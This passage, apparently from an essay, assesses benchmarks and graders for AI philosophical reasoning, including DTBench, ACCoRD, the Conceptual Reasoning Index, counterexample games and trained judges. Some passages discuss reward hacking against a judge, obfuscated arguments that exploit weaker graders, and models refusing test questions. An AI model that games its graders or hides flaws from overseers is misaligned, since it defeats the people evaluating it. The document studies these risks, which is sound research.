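The answer is A for both. The versions here don't resemble each other enough for the two camps' well-known disagreement about copies to matter, though that disagreement might tempt someone to choose C.

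If the versions made the same choice 90% of the time, an evidential decision theorist would expect $13 from keeping and $27 from giving, and so would give. A causal decision theorist would still keep. The evidential decision theorist prefers giving whenever the rate of matching choices is above two-thirds. The question would then be about attitudes, but a test-maker could still get an agreed answer by asking what an evidential decision theorist would choose, since people can work that out equally well whether or not they accept the theory.

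*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between AI models, quotes some of the questions. In a question about attitudes, two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In a capability question, Alice must decide whether to buy a sleep mask before she faces a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

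An evidential decision theorist has a reason to buy the mask. If Alice can see what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, so she will take both. A predictor who foresees this will leave out the million. With the mask on, she faces the ordinary version of the problem, where she takes one box and can expect it to contain the million. One can follow this reasoning without deciding whether evidential decision theory is correct.

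DTBench grew out of *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published in 2024. They had already separated capability from attitudes, since counting the attitude questions towards the score would have meant taking a side in a dispute that divides the experts. They found that models with higher capability scores leaned more towards evidential decision theory. This doesn't establish that the evidential answer is right, because much of the online discussion of Newcomb's problem comes from places like LessWrong, where taking one box is popular, and stronger models may simply have absorbed more of it.

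### What 98% shows

By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 98% on the 407 capability questions, making about eight mistakes. Random guessing scores 40%, because most questions have few options. Cooper and colleagues think a perfect test-taker would score 100% or very close to it, so there is little room for stronger models to score higher.

The best models can reliably work out what a decision theory implies in strange situations, which is useful because nobody can judge a theory without knowing what it implies. A model would need to pass DTBench to be a good guide to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists, though it might pass and still have nothing to contribute.

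The capability questions aren't conceptual questions in Cooper and colleagues' own sense, because they have correct answers that a second expert can check. A test that keeps only the questions on which experts agree leaves out the parts of philosophy where they don't. The models near the top on DTBench are still well below the estimated ceiling on LMCA, which suggests that judging a disputed argument takes more than working out consequences.

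### Rebuilding an argument

Published philosophy is another source of agreed answers, because philosophers can usually agree on what an argument's premises and conclusion are, even if they argue for decades about whether it succeeds. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) uses three articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote them with explicit premises and conclusions. Experts then reviewed the arguments and removed about a third of them, for example because the premises didn't support the conclusion.

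The models under test saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. In one sample prompt, the premises include these two:

1. If only pleasure and pain mattered, nobody could rationally turn down a machine that promises a lifetime of pleasure.
2. People can rationally turn it down.

The conclusion of the experience machine argument is that pleasure isn't the only thing valuable in itself. Someone who thinks everyone should plug into the machine can still reconstruct the argument.

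Another language model marked the answers by matching each claim against the reference version. It calculated precision, the share of the model's claims that matched, and recall, the share of the reference claims that the model found. The score, called F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that lists four conclusions when only one is in the reference version has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.25, so it scores 0.4 even though it found the right answer.

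Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks low given that the arguments came from an encyclopedia. Kierans and colleagues suspected that the models might be refusing to engage with moral theories, so they read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning. Claude was attempting the task, but it lost points in ways that had little to do with moral reasoning. Models often listed several conclusions when the marking required one. They also split claims like "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two and got no credit, because neither half matched the whole claim. Sometimes they stated the conclusion more generally than the reference version.

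In follow-up experiments with five models, changes to the instructions made a large difference:

- When Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to find, the scores of four models rose from between 0.46 and 0.52 to between 0.60 and 0.68.
- A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 in one version of the task.
- Asking for only the single most likely conclusion helped OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which reached 0.67, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.20.

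With the most favourable instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose the instructions after seeing the results. When they gave every model the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Format and framing therefore explain much of the low scores and of the gaps between models, but probably not all of either.

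Some of the improvement may also come from giving the model part of the answer rather than removing an obstacle. Working out that an argument needs three premises, not two, is part of reconstructing it, especially if one is easy to overlook. But the number also depends partly on how finely someone chooses to divide the claims, which a model can't guess from the text.

A more serious problem for measuring reasoning is that the models had apparently learned these arguments already. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, most scores barely fell and some rose. Testing whether a model can follow an argument that is new to it would require unpublished arguments.

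Kierans and colleagues also had no human scores for comparison, and their marker agreed only moderately with a person (kappa of about 0.52). DTBench avoids the marking problem by offering fixed options. When test-takers write their own answers, somebody has to decide whether two sentences express the same claim, which brings back some of the disagreement between raters.

### Answers that can't all be right

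In ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), Cooper and colleagues ask separate instances of a model for probabilities or preferences and check whether the replies satisfy a logical constraint. This check doesn't require a reference answer.

Let A be the claim that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, and B the claim that people can discover them. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.3, and another instance of it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.4. This is impossible, because A is true in every case where both claims are true. If the correct probabilities are a for A and c for both together, then c can't be larger than a, and the two answers are wrong by a combined amount of at least

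(a − 0.3) + (0.4 − c) = 0.1 + (a − c) ≥ 0.1

If a model's answers are inconsistent, a researcher can prove that it has made a mistake, and calculate the mistake's minimum size, without knowing anything about moral truth. But the researcher can't tell which answer is wrong. Cooper and colleagues think inconsistency on a set of questions is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about them by default.

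Language models generated the nearly 14,000 constraints, which are of 18 types. After an automated check, the researchers reviewed some by hand and approved 567, about 4% of the total. Only the approved constraints count towards the combined score.

Checking constraints by hand matters because a faulty one can lower the score for good reasoning. For example, a generated constraint might require the probabilities of consequentialism and virtue ethics to add up to no more than 1, on the grounds that they are rival theories. But the PhilPapers Survey let philosophers endorse more than one theory of ethics, and someone who thinks these two are compatible could reasonably give each a probability of 0.6. Whether one philosophical claim rules out another is often itself a conceptual question. Constraints that hold because of their logical form, like the one about A and B, don't have this problem.

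Other consistency tests use simpler material. *LogiConBench* presents a harder set of logic problems and reports that the best models already exceeded 95% on earlier tests of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, included AA-Symmetry in the second version of its Decision Index. In this test, models answer 120 questions in equivalent forms, with the options reordered or a yes-or-no question negated, and the score depends on how far their probabilities change. AA-Symmetry is closer to the framing experiments, since all versions of a question should get the same answer. In ACCoRD the questions differ, and a model has to keep track of how they are related. As of August 2026, the best models were still well short of perfect consistency on it.

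As with framing effects, random variation between answers can look like a violation. A model whose probabilities average 0.50 for A and 0.45 for "A and B" is consistent on average. But if each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single pair of answers will rate "A and B" as more probable than A about 36% of the time. Averaging ten answers to each question would reduce this to about 13%. The noise is still a defect in an adviser whom people consult once, but it is a different defect from holding incompatible views.

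### Consistency without competence

A model can pass some consistency tests without any reasoning about the claims involved. If it gives every claim a probability of 0.5, it rates A as no less likely than "A and B", and its probabilities for A and not-A add up to 1, as the tests require.

Other constraints would catch this. If exactly one of three theories is true, their probabilities should add up to 1, but this model's would add up to 1.5. Probabilities should also satisfy

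P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and 0.5 isn't 0.5 × 0.5. A varied set of constraints therefore makes the laziest strategy fail somewhere.

However, no set of consistency constraints can rule out absurd views that are consistent and held with certainty. Consider a complete description of how things might be in which fish are the only conscious animals and promises bind people only on Tuesdays. A model that gives a probability of 1 to every claim that is true in this description, and 0 to every other claim, satisfies every law of probability. Although nobody should take its advice, it would get a perfect score for consistency.

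As in the framing experiments, a thoughtful person may score lower on a consistency test than a dogmatist. Philosophers might take the test while still working toward reflective equilibrium, when one of their principles conflicts with an intuition. They could become consistent immediately by discarding whichever belief was less convenient, which would raise their scores but not necessarily improve their thinking.

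Failing a consistency test is much stronger evidence than passing one, because inconsistency proves that something has gone wrong, while consistency is compatible with almost any set of opinions.

### Combining the three tests

The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a weighted average of the three tests:

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

On the index's scale, random guessing scores 0. If the scores for DTBench are rescaled in a straight line, Fable 5's 98% becomes about 97, because guessing already gets 40% of the answers right. The highest possible score on both DTBench and ACCoRD is about 100, but errors in the experts' ratings limit a perfect judge to about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore

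0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91

Cooper and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the leading score as of 10 August 2026, 73.6 with a margin of error of 2.1. They intend to update the index's public website as companies release new models, so a higher score may well have replaced this one. Scores had been rising since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off in August. The trend is based on the most generally capable model each company had at the time of each release. One early point is less reliable because GPT-4 refused to fully answer 18% of the ACCoRD questions.

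A steady rise in the index doesn't show which skill is improving. Scores on DTBench have almost no room left to rise, so further gains have to come from LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues are very uncertain about when models will reach the ceiling on ACCoRD. They plan to drop tests that become too easy and add new ones, including one of how well models write arguments. Those changes would make the index more useful for comparing new models, but harder to interpret as a single trend.

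### What the weights assume

Cooper and colleagues describe LMCA as their primary dataset, and it is reasonable to give the most weight to the only test in which models judge arguments. A model that was perfectly consistent and knew all the decision theory, but couldn't tell good critiques from bad ones, would score just 40. But LMCA is also the test that depends most on one person's judgment. Their announcement offers no calculation that leads to 60% rather than 50% or 80%, and the choice can change which model comes first. Take two invented models:

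| | LMCA | ACCoRD | DTBench | Index at 60/20/20 | Index at 80/10/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 95 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Model Y | 62 | 85 | 97 | 73.6 | 67.8 |

Model Y is narrowly ahead with the official weights but would be clearly behind if LMCA counted for 80%. DTBench also matters less among the best models than its official weight suggests. If those models all score between 95 and 100 on DTBench, it can separate them by at most one point on the index.

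Other indexes involve the same choice. Artificial Analysis cut the weight of two tests in its Decision Index from 25% to 15% each between versions, and removed another test because models had become too good at it.

One alternative is to estimate the influence of each test from the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it does this for its general index of AI capability, using item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In a common version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is

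1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A test that every strong model passes automatically says little about which of them is best. However, this version assumes that a single ability explains the scores on all the tests. If judging arguments and being consistent are separate skills, the calculation will still produce one number for each model, and the number may describe neither skill well.

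The choice of weights depends on whether the three tests measure the same ability. If they do, most sensible weights will rank the models in nearly the same order, and the noisier tests should count for less. If they measure different skills, the index can still be useful, but someone has to judge how much each skill matters for the work they want the model to do, because no statistical method can determine that.

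High correlations between the tests across all models would prove little, because newer models are better at almost everything. As with LMCA alone, the useful comparison is between models of similar general ability. Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led their companies' models on many other benchmarks, but in the index's August scores each was below another model from the same company. Fable 5 was nearly perfect on DTBench, so it must have scored lower than that other model on LMCA or ACCoRD. These results suggest that the index measures something other than general ability, and that skill at decision theory doesn't guarantee skill at the other tasks. The evidence is weak, because small gaps could be noise and Opus 5 supplied the answers wherever Fable 5 refused to give one.

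## Grading the philosophy that AI systems write

The three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index only require a model to rate other people's critiques, state probabilities and preferences, and choose between options, so it could get full marks on all of them without writing an argument of its own. But people who hope that AI will help with philosophy mostly want it to write original work, such as an objection that nobody has raised or a definition that avoids the known counterexamples.

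Judging philosophy and writing it are separate skills. A referee may see that a paper's main distinction doesn't hold up without knowing how to draw a better one, and an inventive philosopher may have many ideas but be a poor judge of which one is worth a paper.

Writing is also harder to test than judging. To test judging, researchers collect expert ratings once and compare every later model's ratings with them. But each model writes something different, so somebody has to grade new work every time, and the score depends on the grader as well as the writer. If the grader can't distinguish deep objections from merely clever ones, a model won't score higher for writing deep ones.

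### Readers as graders

Some early experiments tested only whether readers could tell who had written a text. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collected four of the model's answers to each, and asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were near chance at telling the model's answers from a human philosopher's.

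GPT-3 was a much worse philosopher than Dennett, but it had learned his vocabulary and favourite themes, which is enough to fool people over a short answer. The blog readers were much harder to fool than the ordinary participants, so the result also depends on who is judging. A model can also fail this kind of test by being too good, because answers clearly better than Dennett's would be easy to pick out.

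In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why actions were right or wrong, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some of them. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than the others on almost every dimension, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked which explanations came from a computer, they did significantly better than chance. They may have recognised GPT-4's answers because those answers seemed better, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*).

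Undergraduates had written the human explanations, so GPT-4 did not have strong competition. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

A 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o against a stronger opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Dillion's team got GPT-4o's advice on 50 of these dilemmas and recruited 900 people online to rate it against Appiah's. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, nuance was the only exception, with no significant difference.

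In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the graders. He said that someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. Good advice on a hard dilemma is often unwelcome or surprising, and would lose votes for that reason. In the same article, Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, who ran a similar study, said that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that the advice is good. More careful readers wouldn't solve this problem. Ratings in such a study therefore partly reflect persuasive skill, which researchers need to separate from the quality of the advice.

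Terwiesch's own study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), has better controls. It used only columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model can't have seen Appiah's answers, whereas GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in Dillion's study. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which made the two styles more alike. The graders included academics and clergy with experience of ethical questions. Without knowing who had written what, these experts found GPT-4's advice more useful than Appiah's in 55.5% of comparisons. People recruited online found it more useful in 59.6%, and business students in 51.3%.

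But only 11 experts made these comparisons, and the result is compatible with any true preference rate from about 34% to 75%. This makes it unlikely that experts found GPT-4's advice far worse than Appiah's, but shows little else. And the graders judged how useful the advice was to the person asking, which is different from the quality of the reasoning.

In a further experiment with 642 people, participants who knew who had written each piece of advice preferred Appiah's 53% of the time, compared with 46% for participants who didn't know. Graders of AI philosophy should therefore not be told who wrote the work, though experienced graders may often guess.

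### A competition with philosophers as judges

The most ambitious attempt to have philosophers grade AI writing is an essay competition that Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore launched in 2026. The essays had to be "primarily AI-generated", according to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, but some human guidance was allowed. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October, each with a report on how they had produced it. A committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, John Hawthorne and Herman Cappelen, is judging the essays, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January 2027. The first prize is $3,000, and there is a separate $5,000 pool for creative methods.

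These judges are much better qualified than crowd workers, but their ranking may still be noisy. Suppose they agree about essays no better than journal reviewers agree about manuscripts, with a reliability of 0.34 for one reader. If two judges read each essay, their average mark would have a reliability of about 0.51. With all twelve philosophers the organisers first named, the reliability would be about 0.86, but each of them would have to read every essay.

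The competition's results can also depend on the entrant's judgment, since an entrant could generate 200 drafts and submit the best three. The reports on methods may therefore be more useful than the ranking. A prizewinning essay from a one-line prompt would be strong evidence about the model, but an essay that a philosopher chose and guided through ten revisions would also be evidence about the philosopher. Either way, a win only shows that an essay beat other AI-written essays. To compare it with human work, judges would have to grade it alongside papers by people without knowing which were which.

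### Definitions under attack

Philosophers can't read thousands of essays every time a company releases a model, so researchers often use another language model to grade them. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Counterexample Game* and compared the AI grader's verdicts with people's.

Graduate students in philosophy sometimes pass the time with a game in which one player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first player repairs the definition. In an early example from Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad.

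Drucker and Mahowald had language models play a game with definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One instance of a model attacked the definition, another repaired it, and the process repeated. A repair couldn't switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. In one set of games, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played both sides for ten rounds. In another set, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

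Opus 4.5 was also the judge. It counted a counterexample as valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. To check its verdicts, Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each graded the same 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the games Opus played against itself. They didn't know which round each counterexample came from.

The human raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, and Opus accepted 60%. The paper's figures are enough to reconstruct how all 300 human verdicts compare with Opus's:

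| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

The human rater agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples, but rejected slightly more than half of the counterexamples Opus accepted.

An AI judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with one another and still be far too lenient, because kappa, the measure of agreement used here, allows for how often each rater says yes. Such agreement is a common defense of AI judges, and Opus would pass this test. Its kappa with the individual raters averages 0.33, compared with only 0.27 between pairs of human raters.

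When a judge's verdicts are used to score models, leniency can shrink the gap between the models or even reverse their order. Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a human accepted and 47% of those that a human rejected. If 30% of one model's counterexamples were valid and 50% of another's, a judge with Opus's rates would give them scores of about 59% and 67%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 8. If the weaker model's bad counterexamples were unusually plausible and the judge accepted 65% of them, that model would score 72% and rank above the other.

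We can't assume that the human verdicts are correct either. Everyone accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to defining a game as "an activity done for fun". But the raters split over whether a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again" refuted a definition of accusing. Four of the five raters said that children's make-believe without fixed rules isn't a game. Opus classified it as one, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage, and it could be right about the usage.

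Still, Opus was the more lenient grader in 96 of the 108 disagreements, which suggests a lower standard more than different intuitions. Opus had also written the counterexamples, so whatever made a case seem convincing when Opus wrote it probably did so again when Opus graded it.

### Longer definitions

In the 50-round games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples it accepted fell from 48% to 9%.

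No person graded the long games, so the finding that definitions got longer without getting better depends on Opus, which the human raters had shown to be a lenient judge. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may treat length as a sign of quality. If Opus did so when judging, it would have overrated the later, longer definitions. It still did not rate them as better, so the finding is probably right.

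The share of valid counterexamples may have fallen because the definitions had become hard to attack, or because the attackers had run out of ideas and were raising bad objections. Since accuracy stopped rising early, the attackers' bad objections were probably the main cause. A bad counterexample does harm in this game because another model has to revise the definition in response, and it will often add a clause that fixes nothing. Some definitions also cycled between versions. In the ten-round games about the concept of an expert, the requirement that experts understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times.

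Showing the models the whole history of the game didn't help them find better counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play under the same conditions, so the study can't show that models are worse at this than philosophers, who took years of argument to improve their own definitions. The models were also weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026.

### Grading new critiques with old ones

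Cooper and colleagues have a way to make an AI judge rely less on its own standards. They take a position text from LMCA that already has, say, three critiques with expert ratings, and ask model A to write a fourth. Model B reads the rubric and the three rated critiques, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as "fairly accurate" but give no figures, and the Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't yet include this measure.

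The examples should reduce leniency, because they show model B how harshly the experts grade. They can also help it avoid particular mistakes. Opus 4 gave 0.9 to the critique that Aunt Dahlia's first premise already contains an "ought". A judge that had seen the experts give that critique a 0 would be less likely to give a high score to a reworded version of it.

The examples help least with a critique that resembles none of them, which is what a very good writer would produce. The dataset has only about 2.6 critiques per text, and some texts have only bad ones. A judge can learn from those what the experts dislike in critiques of that text, but not what would have impressed them.

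### A judge trained on expert ratings

Researchers can train a judge on hundreds of ratings instead of showing it a few at a time. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how a team did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Models usually rate LMCA critiques by writing out their reasoning and then giving a number. The number varies from run to run, so researchers have to average several runs, which takes a lot of compute. Training a model to reason this way is also difficult, because someone would have to write examples of excellent reasoning for it to copy, and the experts mostly recorded only numbers.

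The team therefore asked Qwen for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. Before a language model produces a digit, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The researchers read these probabilities directly and took the weighted average. For example, if the model puts 60% on 8, 30% on 7 and 10% on 2, the rating is

0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1

The same critique always gets the same rating, and one quick calculation replaces several long answers.

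In training, the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights so that the model's probabilities formed a bell curve around the expert's rating. If they had trained only the model's average rating to match the expert's, the model could have matched a middling rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The bell curve also penalizes near misses only lightly, which is sensible because the experts' ratings are uncertain.

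The team divided the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate judge on each. All five did better than the untrained Qwen on critiques they hadn't seen, as measured by LMCA's ranking error. Training closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. On one of the five divisions, the researchers also trained for longer:

| Ranking error on one test set | English | Mandarin translation |
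|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 passes through the training data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 passes, with fewer critiques | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training used only 262 critiques. The researchers conclude that models already have much of the ability to judge arguments and that a little training brings it out. Qwen may also have learned Emery Cooper's taste, since her ratings dominate both the training and the test data. Both explanations could be partly true, and testing the trained judge against philosophers outside the team would help to separate them.

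### Worthless critiques with high ratings

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. On a single test set, the untrained Qwen gave ratings of at least 0.9 to 17 of 58 worthless critiques written by models (29%) and about 4 of 42 written by humans (10%). Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The average ratings were 0.72 for the model-written critiques and 0.62 for the human-written ones, so the untrained Qwen rated a typical worthless critique as fairly good, whoever had written it.

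The drop to none after training is weak evidence on its own, because a judge that had learned to avoid high ratings would produce the same result. The lower ranking error is better evidence because it depends only on how the judge orders the critiques of each text.

The trained judge's stable ratings of reworded critiques are only limited evidence that it judges well, because the untrained Qwen's ratings were nearly as stable even though it overrated worthless critiques. The researchers also acknowledge that superficial cues could survive rewording. The judge's advantage over the untrained model held up less well in translation. In Mandarin, it did worse than that model on two of the five test sets, though results from longer training suggest that stopping the training early was part of the reason.

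These weaknesses will matter more if the judge is used for training. The team hopes to use judges of this kind to train other models to write better arguments, by rewarding whatever the judge rates highly. They expect a major challenge to be "reward hacking", in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

An error rate that is harmless in a test can ruin a training run. Suppose that one critique in a thousand contains a trick that the judge badly overrates. A test with 100 critiques has about a 10% chance of including the trick. A training run that generates a million critiques would include it about a thousand times at that rate, and each high rating makes the model more likely to use it again, so the trick may soon appear in every critique.

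A judge that has mainly learned to reject bad work also isn't much help when the writers are good. The strongest models seldom make the crudest mistakes, so a test of their writing has to separate good critiques from excellent ones, and there is much less evidence that training helped the judge do that.

### Whether each generation can grade the next

If AI systems become better philosophers than people, human graders will be less skilled than the systems they grade. Bentham's Bulldog, in the guest essay for Forethought, proposes an "escalating ladder" to get around this. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers modify the systems to score higher. This continues until the systems are somewhat better than most of their graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

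The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Far more people can tell that Parfit's work is excellent than could have written it. If something similar is true at every level, each generation can make the next one slightly better than itself.

Opus 4.5's verdicts on its own counterexamples give this idea some support. Opus wrote all 60 as attempts at valid counterexamples, but when it graded them, it rejected 40%, and the human raters nearly always agreed with those rejections. So it was better at judging counterexamples than at writing them. But it also accepted many counterexamples that the humans rejected, so it caught only some of its mistakes.

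The ladder also requires each generation to reward work better than its own, which takes more than recognizing bad work. Human graders have a poor record of judging the strongest work. The two NeurIPS committees agreed least about which papers were best, and Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers could identify weak papers but not strong ones.

Parfit is also a favourable example. Philosophers have had decades to read his work, attack it and see which attacks failed, while a grader with one anonymous essay has none of that help. Famous philosophers are also by definition the ones whom readers recognized, so any whose work was too good or too strange for their readers would not come to mind as examples.

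Errors could also build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation's standards correlate at 0.9 with the previous generation's, and the new errors are independent of the old ones. After five generations, the correlation with the original philosophers' standards would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and after ten, about 0.35. A bias shared by every generation could do more damage, because the errors would never cancel. If every generation slightly overrates fluent prose, each round of grading selects for more of it.

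A falling correlation with human standards isn't necessarily bad. Better philosophers ought to disagree with us about some things, including what makes an argument good, and a generation of AI systems that is better than its graders could correct their mistakes as well as add its own. But after several generations, people would see AI systems praising arguments that seem odd to them, and they couldn't easily tell whether the standards had improved or drifted.

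Writers could also exploit their graders, intentionally or not. Cooper and colleagues mention the problem of obfuscated arguments, which comes from research on debate between AI systems. An obfuscated argument has many steps, and at least one is wrong, but nobody who examines the argument can find the mistake. They think the problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and they included a clarity rating in LMCA partly for this reason. Clarity ratings help if the grader can tell when it has failed to follow an argument, but a writer that is better than its grader might produce arguments that only seem clear.

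Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI systems and trusting them where they converge. That would catch errors peculiar to one system. It would miss errors that they all share, and systems that learned from the same books and the same earlier graders would share many. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that the ladder is sure to work, and accepts that the ability to recognize good philosophy might stop exceeding the ability to do it at some level. An abrupt stop would be surprising, in the essay's view, given how well the pattern holds in other fields. (The essay also describes an alternative by Carl Shulman, which would choose among AI systems by their success on questions with checkable answers.)

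Grading could become less reliable even if the gap between recognizing good philosophy and producing it narrows only gradually. Researchers can look for this now, while human experts can still check the results. They could have an older model grade critiques by a series of newer and stronger models, then compare its ratings with the experts' ratings. If the older model's ratings get worse as the newer models improve, the rate of decline would indicate how much stronger than its grader a new model can safely be.

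## What a valid test of AI conceptual work would need

Suppose an AI company is considering letting a model choose which lines of alignment research to pursue, because the model has a high LMCA score. The company would be assuming that the score reflects how well the model judged the critiques in the test, that it would judge other critiques about as well, that a good judge of critiques also does good research, and that the model is good enough at research for this decision. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

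Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that test-makers write down every inference in the chain from the test-taker's answers to the decision, then look for evidence for each one. If one inference fails, strong evidence for the others doesn't justify the decision. Test-makers validate a particular use of the scores rather than the test itself, so LMCA could be good enough for comparing two models but not for deciding whether either should direct research.

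*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications. *Validation of educational assessments* gives examples of the evidence they need, such as rater training for scoring, and a sampling plan and agreement between raters for generalization. For AI conceptual work, the argument would look roughly like this:

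| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score reflects how good the answers are, not their style or format | A tested rubric, well-chosen raters, checks for bias |
| Generalization | The system would score about the same with other items, raters and prompts | A sampling plan, enough items, agreement between raters |
| Extrapolation | Systems that score well also do good conceptual work outside the test | Results on different tests and in real research |
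| Implications | Relying on a system with this score turns out well | A record of what happened when people relied on it |

### How often AI benchmarks supply the evidence

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. Most of the benchmarks lacked evidence for at least one of these inferences:

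- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 17.1% drew at least some of their items at random from a defined set of tasks.
- 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting.
- 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Even the 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was only moderate (a kappa of about 0.52). Experts judging whether a test is valid therefore have some of the same disagreements as experts judging an argument.

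The review doesn't cover LMCA, which came later and does report margins of error. LMCA's main gaps are in the choice of raters and in the evidence that its scores predict performance on work outside the test.

### Ratings that reflect quality

One person rated nearly all of LMCA's critiques, and the other raters were mostly her colleagues, so a taste they shared would be mistaken for quality. A better panel would include people who disagree about the topic of each text. For a text on Newcomb's problem, half the raters could be causal decision theorists and half evidential decision theorists. If each camp overrates attacks on the other's theory by about the same amount, the errors cancel in the average.

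The gap between the camps is also worth reporting, because it shows how much the ratings depend on what people already believe. It would be better to keep the items with the largest gaps, since dropping them would raise agreement but remove the most disputed arguments, which are the reason for having such a test. It would also be better to score each model against both camps. A model that matches one camp much better than the other has probably learned that camp's opinions.

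The test-makers can improve the rubric on practice items that never enter the test, but they should finalize it before anyone rates the real items. Otherwise they could keep changing it until the raters agreed. Cooper and colleagues found that raters had the most trouble with strengths between about 0.2 and 0.8, where they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3. Near the ends of the scale, even a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually came from something they could identify. A rubric for difficult items might therefore use a few broad steps in the middle, or ask which of two critiques is better.

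Raters should also record their ratings before discussing them, so that they don't influence one another. LMCA keeps the original rating whenever someone revises it, so researchers can report agreement before and after revisions.

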